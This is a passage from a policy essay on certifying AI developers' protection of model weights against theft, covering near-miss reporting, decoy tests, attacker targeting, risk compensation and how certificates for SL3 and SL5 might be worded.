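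Developers could confidentially report thefts, attempted thefts and near misses to a government office that publishes only totals. Near misses are valuable because they are more common than thefts. If each developer had a 3% yearly risk of theft and there were 20 near misses for every theft, 50 developer-years would produce about 30 near misses but only one or two thefts. Thirty near misses might be enough to reveal a large difference between developers with good grades and those with bad grades.

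As with breach records, developers with better detection will report more, so raw totals would be misleading. Combining reports with decoy tests would help, because testers know how many attempts they made and can work out what share the developer detected.

Whatever the design, publishing the result could help thieves choose a target. Suppose an attacker would have a 5% chance of success at each of four developers and a 30% chance at a fifth. An attacker who chooses at random succeeds 10% of the time. With a reliable published grade, the attacker can choose the fifth developer and succeed 30% of the time. A capable state may well be able to find the weakest developer on its own. Publication would then add little to the danger and would put pressure on that developer to improve. As a precaution, an assessor could first give the grade to the developer and the government, and publish it after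 the developer has had time to make repairs.

### Whether an imperfect certificate is better than none

Without certificates, outsiders must rely largely on what developers say about themselves. Some companies have committed to protecting weights from criminals and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Even a detailed statement is hard to judge. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told The Indian Express that staff had been raising concerns about its security since before late 2022, some arguing that its controls were lax. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. Outsiders can't tell how much of each account is true of the company today.

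An independent assessor could settle much of this dispute without being able to predict thefts. The assessor could check who can copy the weights, whether the limits on outgoing data work, and whether anyone notices a stolen decoy, none of which requires a large sample. These checks would also catch the worst exaggerations, like the score of 104 that MORSECORP reported for itself. Supporters of certificates can reasonably argue that this would be a large improvement on what the public has now.

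Critics worry that people would take greater risks because of the certificate. Suppose it leads developers to make repairs that cut the yearly risk of theft from 10% to 6%. A government that trusts the certificate then allows them to build models whose theft would do twice as much harm. The expected harm rises by a fifth (0.06 × 2 = 0.12, compared with 0.10), even though security improved. This could easily happen, because several developers' own policies already tie stronger security to more dangerous models.

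The critics' argument depends on decision-makers reading more into a certificate than the tests support, and the certificate's wording can make that less likely. People could easily take "SL3 certified" to mean that the weights are safe from criminals. They would find it harder to misread a statement that ten independent teams, each with $1 million and an employee's log-in details, failed to steal a decoy between March and August, and that nobody tested the defences against a state.

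A certificate of this kind seems better than a developer's description of its own security for attackers up to about SL3, because testers can imitate many of them and the results would sometimes embarrass the developer. For SL5, an assessor could confirm that particular defences exist but would have almost no evidence about how often they would hold. Publishing the list of defences and leaving the level blank would be more honest.
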